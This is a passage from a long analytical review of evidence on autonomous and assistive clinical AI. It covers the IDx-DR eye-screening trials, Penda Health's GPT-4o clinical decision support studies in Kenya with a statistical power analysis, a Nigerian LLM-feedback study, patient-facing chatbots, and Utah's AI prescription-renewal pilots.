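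The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites and compared the software with expert readers who had better images. The software flagged 173 of 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy. After a planned statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Sensitivity had been 97% in a laboratory study of a nearly identical system, where the experts judged the same images as the software. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside firm held the locked software and the results until the end.

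The software's narrow focus means it can miss signs of other eye diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them. An eye doctor might have caught those cases during an ordinary exam. Broader software would help, although Abràmoff and colleagues point out that the evidence for screening is much weaker for glaucoma than for diabetic retinopathy.

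In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* says that the manufacturer, rather than the clinician, takes on contractual liability for the result, and calls the arrangement exceptional.

### Whether more patients get care

Accurate screening saves sight only if patients show up for it and then for treatment. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either the AI exam during a diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye doctor plus some teaching about why the exam mattered. All 81 people in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

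The 100% follows almost automatically from the design, since these patients were already in the clinic, but that convenience is the device's main benefit. The follow-up result is harder to interpret. Of the 25 patients the software flagged, 16 (64%) saw an eye doctor within six months. The paper compares this with the 22% in the control group, but those patients had only been told to get a routine check, while the 25 had just heard that they had a disease. A specialist's review of the images implies that about 15 of the 25 did not have it and so did not need the visit.

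RAIDERS, a trial in Rwanda described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, is a cleaner test of whether faster results get more people to referral appointments. The AI flagged 275 of the 827 people screened for referral. Researchers randomized these people to get the result immediately or later, after a human had graded the images. Of those told immediately, 51.5% went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Almost half of those told immediately still did not go, and neither trial measured eyesight.

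### Google's system in Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed nurses using Google's retinopathy software in eleven clinics in Thailand. Patients there could wait up to 10 weeks for a specialist's reading, and the software could give a result in 10 minutes, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. But its developers had trained it on high-resolution images, while nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light, and it rejected many of the pictures. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that slow internet connections also delayed screening, and that staff worried about the time and money patients would need for an extra trip.

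A more general model would not have fixed the lighting or the internet connection. Training on worse photographs or a better routine for taking photographs might have reduced the rejections. In the IDx-DR trial, only 65% of patients had usable pictures on the first attempt, but with retries and eye drops the software gave an answer for 96%. Google's system did better in a later study of 7,651 Thai patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, with 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image in that study, so it did not test the software working alone.

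### Why autonomy was acceptable here

Regulators have let software control insulin even though the drug can kill. This works partly because each action is small. The controller can change the flow of one drug for five minutes, and the next reading shows whether glucose is moving the right way. An agent that started antibiotics for sepsis would be making a bigger decision and might not find out for days whether it was right.

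Eye screening lacks that feedback. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* observes that removing the clinician also removes the corrections that could improve the software. The eye exam is tolerable because its errors have limited consequences. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who then decides about treatment. A missed case is more serious, but the patient should have another test within a year, and many of these patients would otherwise have had no exam.

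Both tasks also have a target that people can check. Glucose can be measured, and eye specialists have an agreed scale for grading retinopathy. Sepsis has no such target, because experts disagree about who has it.

A fixed task also gave the FDA a short, definite list of things to test, which a general agent that prescribes or advises does not. Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) reports that the FDA authorized Control-IQ that year through a route for new kinds of low- to moderate-risk device. The FDA could then judge Omnipod 5 by comparing it with Control-IQ. Changes to a device need another review, but it can be quick. The FDA (2025) cleared one submission for Control-IQ+, a later version, in 68 days, and its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) shows that another took 73 days.

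Few medical decisions are as easy to bound and check as these two, so the devices do not show that narrow tools could decide without a clinician throughout medicine. But for decisions like these, a company can measure how often its software is wrong and what each error costs, which is probably why the maker of IDx-DR was willing to accept liability.

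## A language model checking clinicians' decisions in Kenya

Insulin pumps and eye-screening software each do one specific job. A primary care clinician may see a feverish infant, a pregnant woman and a man with chest pain within an hour, and nobody could run a separate narrow tool for every complaint. A general-purpose model's breadth ought to help most in this kind of work. The strongest test of this so far took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and often no senior colleague to consult.

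### From fixed rules to a language model

Penda first tried a narrow tool. In 2019 and 2020, it added decision trees to its electronic records to remind officers how to handle some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines exceeded 90% within a year, compared with 40% nationally, though Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. But the decision trees covered few conditions, and officers still took incomplete histories and made wrong diagnoses.

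AI Consult, which followed in 2024, uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. At first it ran only when an officer clicked a button, which happened in about 60% of visits. Since January 2025 it has run automatically. Whenever the officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the model everything entered so far except the patient's name. It adds instructions about Kenyan diseases, local guidelines and what counts as a serious problem.

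The model responds in about three seconds. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer may open or ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on. The officer can then change the plan or leave it, and the model cannot order or prescribe anything. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

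OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a visit in which an officer diagnosed tonsillitis. The patient's blood test also showed anaemia, which the officer added to the diagnosis after AI Consult pointed it out. A tool built for sore throats would not have checked for anaemia. In Aguirre's scheme, AI Consult is very general but has almost no autonomy, the reverse of an insulin pump.

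### Fewer errors in the notes

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently and recorded what it would have flagged. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The error rates below cover the period after the first month and are calculated from the published relative reductions and numbers needed to treat.

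| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

During the first month, officers often ignored the red alerts, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached officers individually and told them how they ranked against their colleagues in resolving red alerts. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed near 40% for officers without the tool. Officers also seem to have learned from the alerts, because the share of their visits in which the model's first check was red fell from 45% to 35%.

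The physicians could judge only what officers had written down. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement may be better record-keeping. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% by the physicians' ratings, but 22% when Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model rate the notes. A larger reduction would be expected if the alerts had taught officers to write what a language model looks for. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

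Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better. Most of those errors therefore did no harm that a patient would notice within eight days. Patients' reports can also mislead. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

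### The randomized trial

A cluster-randomized trial began at Penda on April 22, 2025, four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that 52 clinical officers had AI Consult and 51 did not. Together they saw 9,691 enrolled patients. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A treatment failure meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two physicians judged each reported event.

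Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial did not show a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, they saw 90 and 585. In a hypothetical trial with two clinics, the AI could cut failures by a fifth at both and still have a higher overall failure rate if most of its patients attended the clinic where failures are more common.

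| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Random assignment would have balanced the clinics if there had been thousands of officers, but the 16 clinics had only 103, about six each, and some officers saw far more patients than others.

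The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, although it depends on a statistical model and few events. The model's estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the average clinic had only about 12 failures and the model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average. The likely effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

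The trial may also have understated the effect. Many officers in the control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study, which ended the same week, and may have kept the habits they learned. A software error also briefly gave some of them access during the trial.

### Better notes, ignored advice and cheaper antibiotics

Six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 of the trial's notes. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so the physicians may have been rating some text the model wrote.

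Measures of specific decisions differed little. Among patients with a fever, officers made the correct choice about antibiotics for 42% with AI Consult and 46% without it. Among the adults they assessed, they newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% with AI Consult and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so they fully followed at most 21% of the safe and appropriate advice. The physicians thought the officer's response was justified in 28% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

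In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one officer, Vyonne Njeri, is more positive about the advice. She finds it helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. She was about to send home a four-month-old who seemed to have a cold when a yellow alert about the child's heart rate led her to listen to the heart. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

The model cost about $0.04 per patient. After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower with AI Consult. Officers may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, since feverish patients received them about as often in both groups. Over Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, that would save about $60,000 and add $16,000 in model fees, not counting software and training. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, so the saving needs confirmation.

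### How large a trial would have to be

The trial's designers set out to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to ask of a pop-up on a screen. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, the square bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0177 = 0.0373 and the squared difference is 0.000004, so n is about 73,000.

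With about 4,700 patients per group, the trial could reliably detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% only if the rate dropped to about 1.3% or lower, or to about 1.1% or lower after allowing for the clustering of patients by officer. If AI Consult lowers the odds of failure by 23%, the rate would fall to about 1.55%. A trial would need about 13,000 patients per group to detect that, before allowing for clustering.

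Running the trial at Penda for longer would not have been enough to detect a fall to 1.8%. The designers assumed that clustering would multiply the required number of patients by 1.5, at about 90 patients per officer. By the formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, ρ is about 0.0056. However many patients each officer sees, 52 officers can therefore provide no more information than 52/0.0056, or about 9,300, independent patients. At 90 patients each, detecting that fall would take about 1,200 officers per group.

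Hospitalizations and deaths were rarer still, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. Detecting a 20% drop in these would take nearly 100,000 patients per group, again before adjusting for clustering. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures.

### The same patients, seen by a physician

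The Kenyan evidence for better decisions comes from physicians who read notes and never met the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors who had seen the patient would also find that a language model improved decisions. In two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients, drafted a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later scored the draft and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

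The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after the feedback, and in 95% of visits they said it had helped them give better care. But the on-site physicians found that 63% of the revised plans were not fully appropriate, compared with 64% of the original ones. The revised plans omitted needed medicines slightly less often but included more tests of no clinical use.

Academic physicians who read the notes for 59 of these patients found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that by 16 percentage points. In the on-site physicians' assessments of the same patients, the error rate fell by only 4 points, which could be chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, because the academic reviewers gave more credit for treating it. They may know more about its long-term risks, or the on-site physicians may have known better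 whether a patient would keep taking the pills.

Laboratory results give an objective measure of the feedback's effect. After the feedback, health workers ordered 27 more tests for anaemia, and one was positive, although 11% of the adults screened had anaemia. They also ordered 15 more tests for urinary infection, of which one was positive, and dropped some unnecessary malaria tests. The feedback did not significantly improve how well treatment matched patients' conditions.

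The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. The health workers followed a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer, so they were only a little better than chance at picking good advice. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard and the health workers were not treating anyone, so the study can't show what would have happened to patients. The results suggest that the Kenyan ratings, which were also based on notes, overstate how much care improved.

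### Why patients may have done no better

AI Consult may do nothing for patients. The Nigerian results and the unchanged decisions about fever and blood pressure in Kenya are consistent with that. The trial rules out neither this possibility nor a useful effect.

A benefit too small to detect is at least as plausible. If treatment errors caused every treatment failure in the trial and AI Consult cut those errors by 13%, as in the 2025 study, failures would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. A trial would need about 43,000 patients per group to detect that change, or about 176,000 per group if errors caused only half of the failures. The trial's estimate of a 23% reduction in failures is therefore probably high.

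Any benefit may be concentrated in a few serious cases. Korom and colleagues describe two patients who died but might have survived if their officers had seen and followed the alerts. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer did not have the tool. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose officer may never have seen the alerts because they did not display reliably in the first weeks. In Nigeria, the share of plans that could have caused severe harm fell from about 3% to 2%, though this too could be chance.

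The trial also used an old model, GPT-4o from 2024, and its paper treats the results as a snapshot because newer models are likely to reason better. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for speed, as slower models might have answered after the officer had decided. Its advice could have been better, since physicians in the 2025 study found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the model's last treatment check came back green. But OpenAI wrote in 2025 that "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor", and the trial supports this at least for the red alerts, where officers did not follow a good deal of sound advice.

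What happens outside the consultation could still limit the benefit of a better model. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care involves illnesses that get better by themselves. For other patients, the result depends on whether they can afford the medicine and take it. The trial's 14-day follow-up was also too short to show any benefit from treating high blood pressure or diabetes, which takes years to appear.

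These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not distinguish between them. A small benefit is the most likely explanation given the gap between errors and failures, since most patients recovered whether or not their treatment was right.

### Whether more autonomy would help

AI Consult's main advantage over Penda's earlier rules was that it covered a wider range of cases, and neither Kenyan study suggests that a narrower tool would have done better. But the rules had already raised adherence for common conditions, which left the language model less to improve. No study compared AI Consult directly with the rules.

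The case for more autonomy is based on the red alerts. By the physicians' judgement, software that carried out the advice in all 1,000 reviewed cases would have acted safely and appropriately in 918. The physicians approved of the officers' own responses in 284. OpenAI suggests a modest step toward autonomy, an agent that makes changes in the record once the clinician confirms them.

But the physicians who approved the advice had read only the notes, and in Nigeria such physicians judged the advice more favourably than doctors who had met the patient. The model also has only the notes, so it cannot hear a heart murmur or notice a symptom that the officer did not record. Missing information explains only part of the problem. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's own findings in place of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one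 suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

Earlier results are also a reason for caution. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from AI Consult's use between July and September 2024. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and clinicians let 67 of these, more than half, into the final notes. In 118 records, the tool helped the clinician remove a risk completely. Removing clinicians from the decision would let through the rest of the harmful advice, but would also ensure that patients got the good advice.

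An AI that takes histories directly from patients might supply some of the missing information. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University told NPR that the greater gain may be in access to care, which the trial did not measure.

A larger test may soon be possible. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, which funded the Kenyan trial, committed $50 million to bringing AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. If the clinics received the tools in random order and each had two or three clinicians, a study with that many clinicians could detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%.

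## Chatbots and agents that deal with patients directly

In the Kenyan trial, a language model advised clinical officers. Many people can't reach even a clinical officer, and their need is the best argument for a general agent that treats patients itself. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. That is one physician for about 3,300 people. Two 20-minute visits a year for each of them would take 2,200 hours, which is more than a full-time job, not counting hospital patients.

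### What a general agent could add

A system that could take a history, make a diagnosis, prescribe and check on the patient a week later would provide care where there is none. No single-task tool does all of this. Ranisch and Salloch retell a hypothetical case in which a network of agents cares for a woman with pelvic pain. One agent acts as her general practitioner, and others handle radiology, pathology, surgery, scheduling and insurance.

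Rich countries have a milder version of the same problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider.

Access is only part of the problem. The Kenyan trial's paper also reports that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Their problem was the quality of care. An agent on a phone also can't draw blood, listen to a heart or hand over a drug, so it would need a health worker, a laboratory and a pharmacy nearby.

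An agent that manages a whole illness also has more chances to go wrong. Suppose it takes the history, orders tests, makes the diagnosis, prescribes and follows up, and gets each of these five steps right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing catches them, it gets all five steps right for 0.95⁵, or 77%, of patients. Ranisch and Salloch call this error propagation. But if the follow-up repaired half of the mistakes made in the first four steps, about 91% of patients would end up with the right care, compared with 86% if every step were 97% reliable and nothing repaired the errors. Whether 91% is good enough depends on how much harm the errors do and on whether patients would otherwise see a competent doctor or nobody.

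### People asking chatbots about symptoms

The simplest patient-facing system is a general chatbot that answers questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, tested whether one helps. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

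| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. The models had the medical knowledge, since they named a relevant condition almost every time they received the full scenario. But people often gave the models an incomplete description and often failed to pick the right suggestion out of the answer.

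The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and a person with real chest pain can describe it better and has more reason to read the reply carefully. The models also date from 2024. A newer one might ask for the missing details, which would be an improvement in conversation rather than medical knowledge. But developers can't confirm this with simulated patients alone. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results did not predict how real users would fail.

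### Chatbots that conduct the interview

A chatbot that leads the conversation depends less on patients knowing what to mention. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of one with 2,069 patients at two Chinese medical centres. The chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a referral report. Consultations were about 29% shorter for patients who used the chatbot by themselves than for those who did not use it, and specialists rated care coordination more highly. These results measure the process of care rather than patients' health, and a specialist still made every decision.

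Google's AMIE, a language model trained for medical conversation, comes closer to acting as a clinician. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025), actors playing patients consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat. Specialists rated AMIE better than the physicians on 30 of 32 measures. However, text chat suits a language model, and most physicians rarely consult that way.

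In a later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026), AMIE chatted with 100 real patients before their appointments while a person watched every chat and could step in. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Physicians' plans for managing the illness were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The study had no control group. Because each patient went on to see a physician, it tested AMIE's interviewing and reasoning but not its ability to care for patients.

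Most research on medical agents involves patients less directly than this. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, collected 557 studies published up to July 2026 and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small panels of experts.

### Prescription renewal in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as it keeps to its contract. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

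Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes a Utah pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. A patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks her medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4. The software can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The list leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. Although Doctronic uses generative AI, the pilot limits it to one narrow task.

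The contract reduces human review in phases. In the first, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the software sends renewals directly and physicians check them afterwards, and in the third they check only a random sample. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic originally qualified for the second phase after 250 renewals in total, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own and the state must approve the move. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires the company to tell users that they are dealing with AI and to report to the state every month.

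### The first nine months of renewals

Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and summarized by Nonalgorithmic. In early November a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request, as Tanner reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026). The change in the rules helps to explain why. The pilot would probably have qualified for the second phase by then under the original rule. But if the completed renewals were spread evenly over three or more groups of medicines, no group would have reached 250.

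The company's own figures for the first five months look good. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician did not approve, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Out of 100 cases, the software would recommend 72 renewals. A first physician would object to about 6 of them, and both physicians would object to about 2. The software would refuse or pass on the other 28, and physicians would consider about 9 of those refusals overcautious. The 72% seems inconsistent with the AI completing only about a quarter of requests, unless many requests ended before it reached a decision.

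The 97% is a generous measure of agreement. If two physicians each independently have a 50% chance of approving a doubtful renewal, at least one will approve it 75% of the time. The physicians also judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement doesn't show that the AI gathered everything important. For example, a patient with failing kidneys may keep collecting metformin, a diabetes drug that the kidneys clear, and her pharmacy record will look normal to both the software and the physician.

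The state has since begun its own review, using ten volunteer clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports that 13 of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If the reviewers looked only at completed renewals, the rate is at least 2%, roughly in line with the company's figure.

Doctronic says that no patient has come to harm. As a rule of thumb, when nothing goes wrong in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so even 600 renewals without a serious injury would be consistent with one injury in every 200. Passing the first 250 renewals gives less assurance about a group of medicines, because a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing among them. The state can learn from those 250 whether the software follows the rules, but it would need many thousands to learn whether the software is as safe as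 a doctor.

Utah has even less evidence of benefit. About three months into the pilot, the office had no robust evidence and had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, according to its status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The policy memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription, but his figure includes patients who can't afford the drug, which an easier renewal doesn't fix. A patient who would otherwise have phoned her doctor's office saves time, but her health doesn't improve. The pilot improves health only when it renews a prescription that would otherwise have lapsed, and nobody has yet counted those renewals.

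### What the software can't see

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot, which the board had learned of only after the agreement was in place. In its letter, quoted in KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, the board argued that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, said he often finds that a patient's condition has changed after six months. The state declined to stop the pilot and later set up a working group with the board.

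The office raises the same concern in its memorandum. The software relies on pharmacy dispensing records. A full medical record would also include blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes, any of which might show that a drug is no longer suitable. The office concedes that this additional information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

The memorandum argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed than Doctronic's. Covering doctors approve requests from a queue with little review, and telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days without asking the prescriber. The memorandum therefore recommends that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or take a free video visit, but still serve those who decline both.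 Requiring one or the other would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who have the most to gain.

That argument also depends on the claim that the approved list excludes the drugs for which records matter most. The same memorandum undercuts that claim by proposing that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban have current laboratory results on file, and that those on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, add that public documents don't show that the software can access laboratory results. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

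More intelligence would not solve this problem, because the software lacks data. More autonomy might help if the software could then order a missing blood test, but a fixed rule could do that too. If a drug requires a known test at a known interval, the software needs only the date and result of the last test.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has gone further with two other companies, allowing them to assess new complaints and recommend treatment. Expect Fitness covers physical therapy, and Nolla Health covers mild to moderate acne. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes Nolla's $4.99-a-month app, which scans the patient's face, scores the acne and chooses from eight approved topical treatments. Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them and the next 400 afterwards. After that, they review at least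 a tenth of the total.

Acne is a cautious choice for the same reasons that regulators accepted automated insulin dosing. The software can take only a few actions, and patients can see whether their skin improves. Nolla's chief executive says the worst side effects are local irritation and dryness. The state says that the harder a harm is to undo, the less willing it is to test the system. Every pilot excludes emergencies and unstable patients, so a general agent is not allowed to treat the patients who would benefit most from it.

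### Whether any clinical AI works unsupervised

For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, researchers and clinicians in the United States between August and December 2025. They concluded that fully autonomous AI systems do not exist in clinical care. One participant described current systems as "0% autonomous", and another knew of none that makes a clinical judgment by itself.

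Taken literally, the finding was wrong even then, because automated eye exams and insulin pumps already worked without a clinician's approval. But the participants were mostly discussing systems built on language models, and the finding still appears to hold for those in late 2026. A practitioner authorized every Doctronic renewal in early November, and Nolla's first 100 prescriptions also need a doctor's approval. However, both companies now have a written route to working without prior review.

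The interviews also show that clinical use lags behind the marketing. Participants reported success with note-taking, billing and scheduling, where a mistake rarely hurts anyone. One described an assistant for programming brain implants that cuts a clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to 5, though the clinician still checks the result.

### Limits of ability and limits of responsibility

Some of the obstacles described in the interviews are software failures. One participant asked several times which clinical trials a patient could join, and the answer was sometimes four and sometimes none. Another warned that leaving out a drug's dose in milligrams is immediately dangerous. The interviews took place before the current generation of models, and better models should make fewer of these mistakes.

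Other problems would remain even with a much better model. One participant pointed out that ordering a wheelchair involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms, so software that fills in the forms does only part of the job. A general agent that could negotiate with all of these people would have an advantage over a narrow one here, but only if it had access to their computer systems.

Legal responsibility is a separate obstacle. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues write that under US malpractice law, a physician can be blamed both for following bad advice from AI and for ignoring good advice. That gives physicians a reason to check everything. Utah addresses this by putting a licensed physician's name on every prescription and requiring each company to insure itself against claims over its AI.

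Doctronic, however, tried to limit its liability in its terms of service. In May the office objected to a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and to a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office now says that its contracts forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. But according to Nonalgorithmic, researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* at the end of August that the terms still capped damages and required private arbitration.

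Changing the law could remove part of this obstacle. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a proposal in Congress to let AI qualify as a prescriber if a state authorizes it and the FDA approves it. Tanner reports that governors in 22 states had signed 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026. But liability also depends partly on how well the AI performs. The maker of the autonomous eye exam accepted liability for one fixed, tested task. Nobody has measured how often an agent that treats any complaint is wrong, and its error rate will differ between complaints.

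Trust should also rest on evidence. One physician in the interviews distinguished trust from trustworthiness, since a company can persuade people to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Another participant suggested that a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a later visit can correct a mistake, but not in an emergency room. By that standard, an agent should start with patients it can follow up, and its developers should have to show that it detects when those patients get worse.

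Human checking also limits how much care an agent can add. If a physician needs two minutes to review a renewal, she can approve 30 an hour, however fast the software is. If she reviews one in ten, she can supervise 300 an hour. In Utah, the software still saves patients a trip even if a physician reviews every renewal. In a country with one physician for 3,300 people, a general agent would need physicians to review only about one in ten of its diagnoses and new prescriptions to make much difference, and unreviewed mistakes there do far more harm than in renewals.

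## Drug discovery with specialised models

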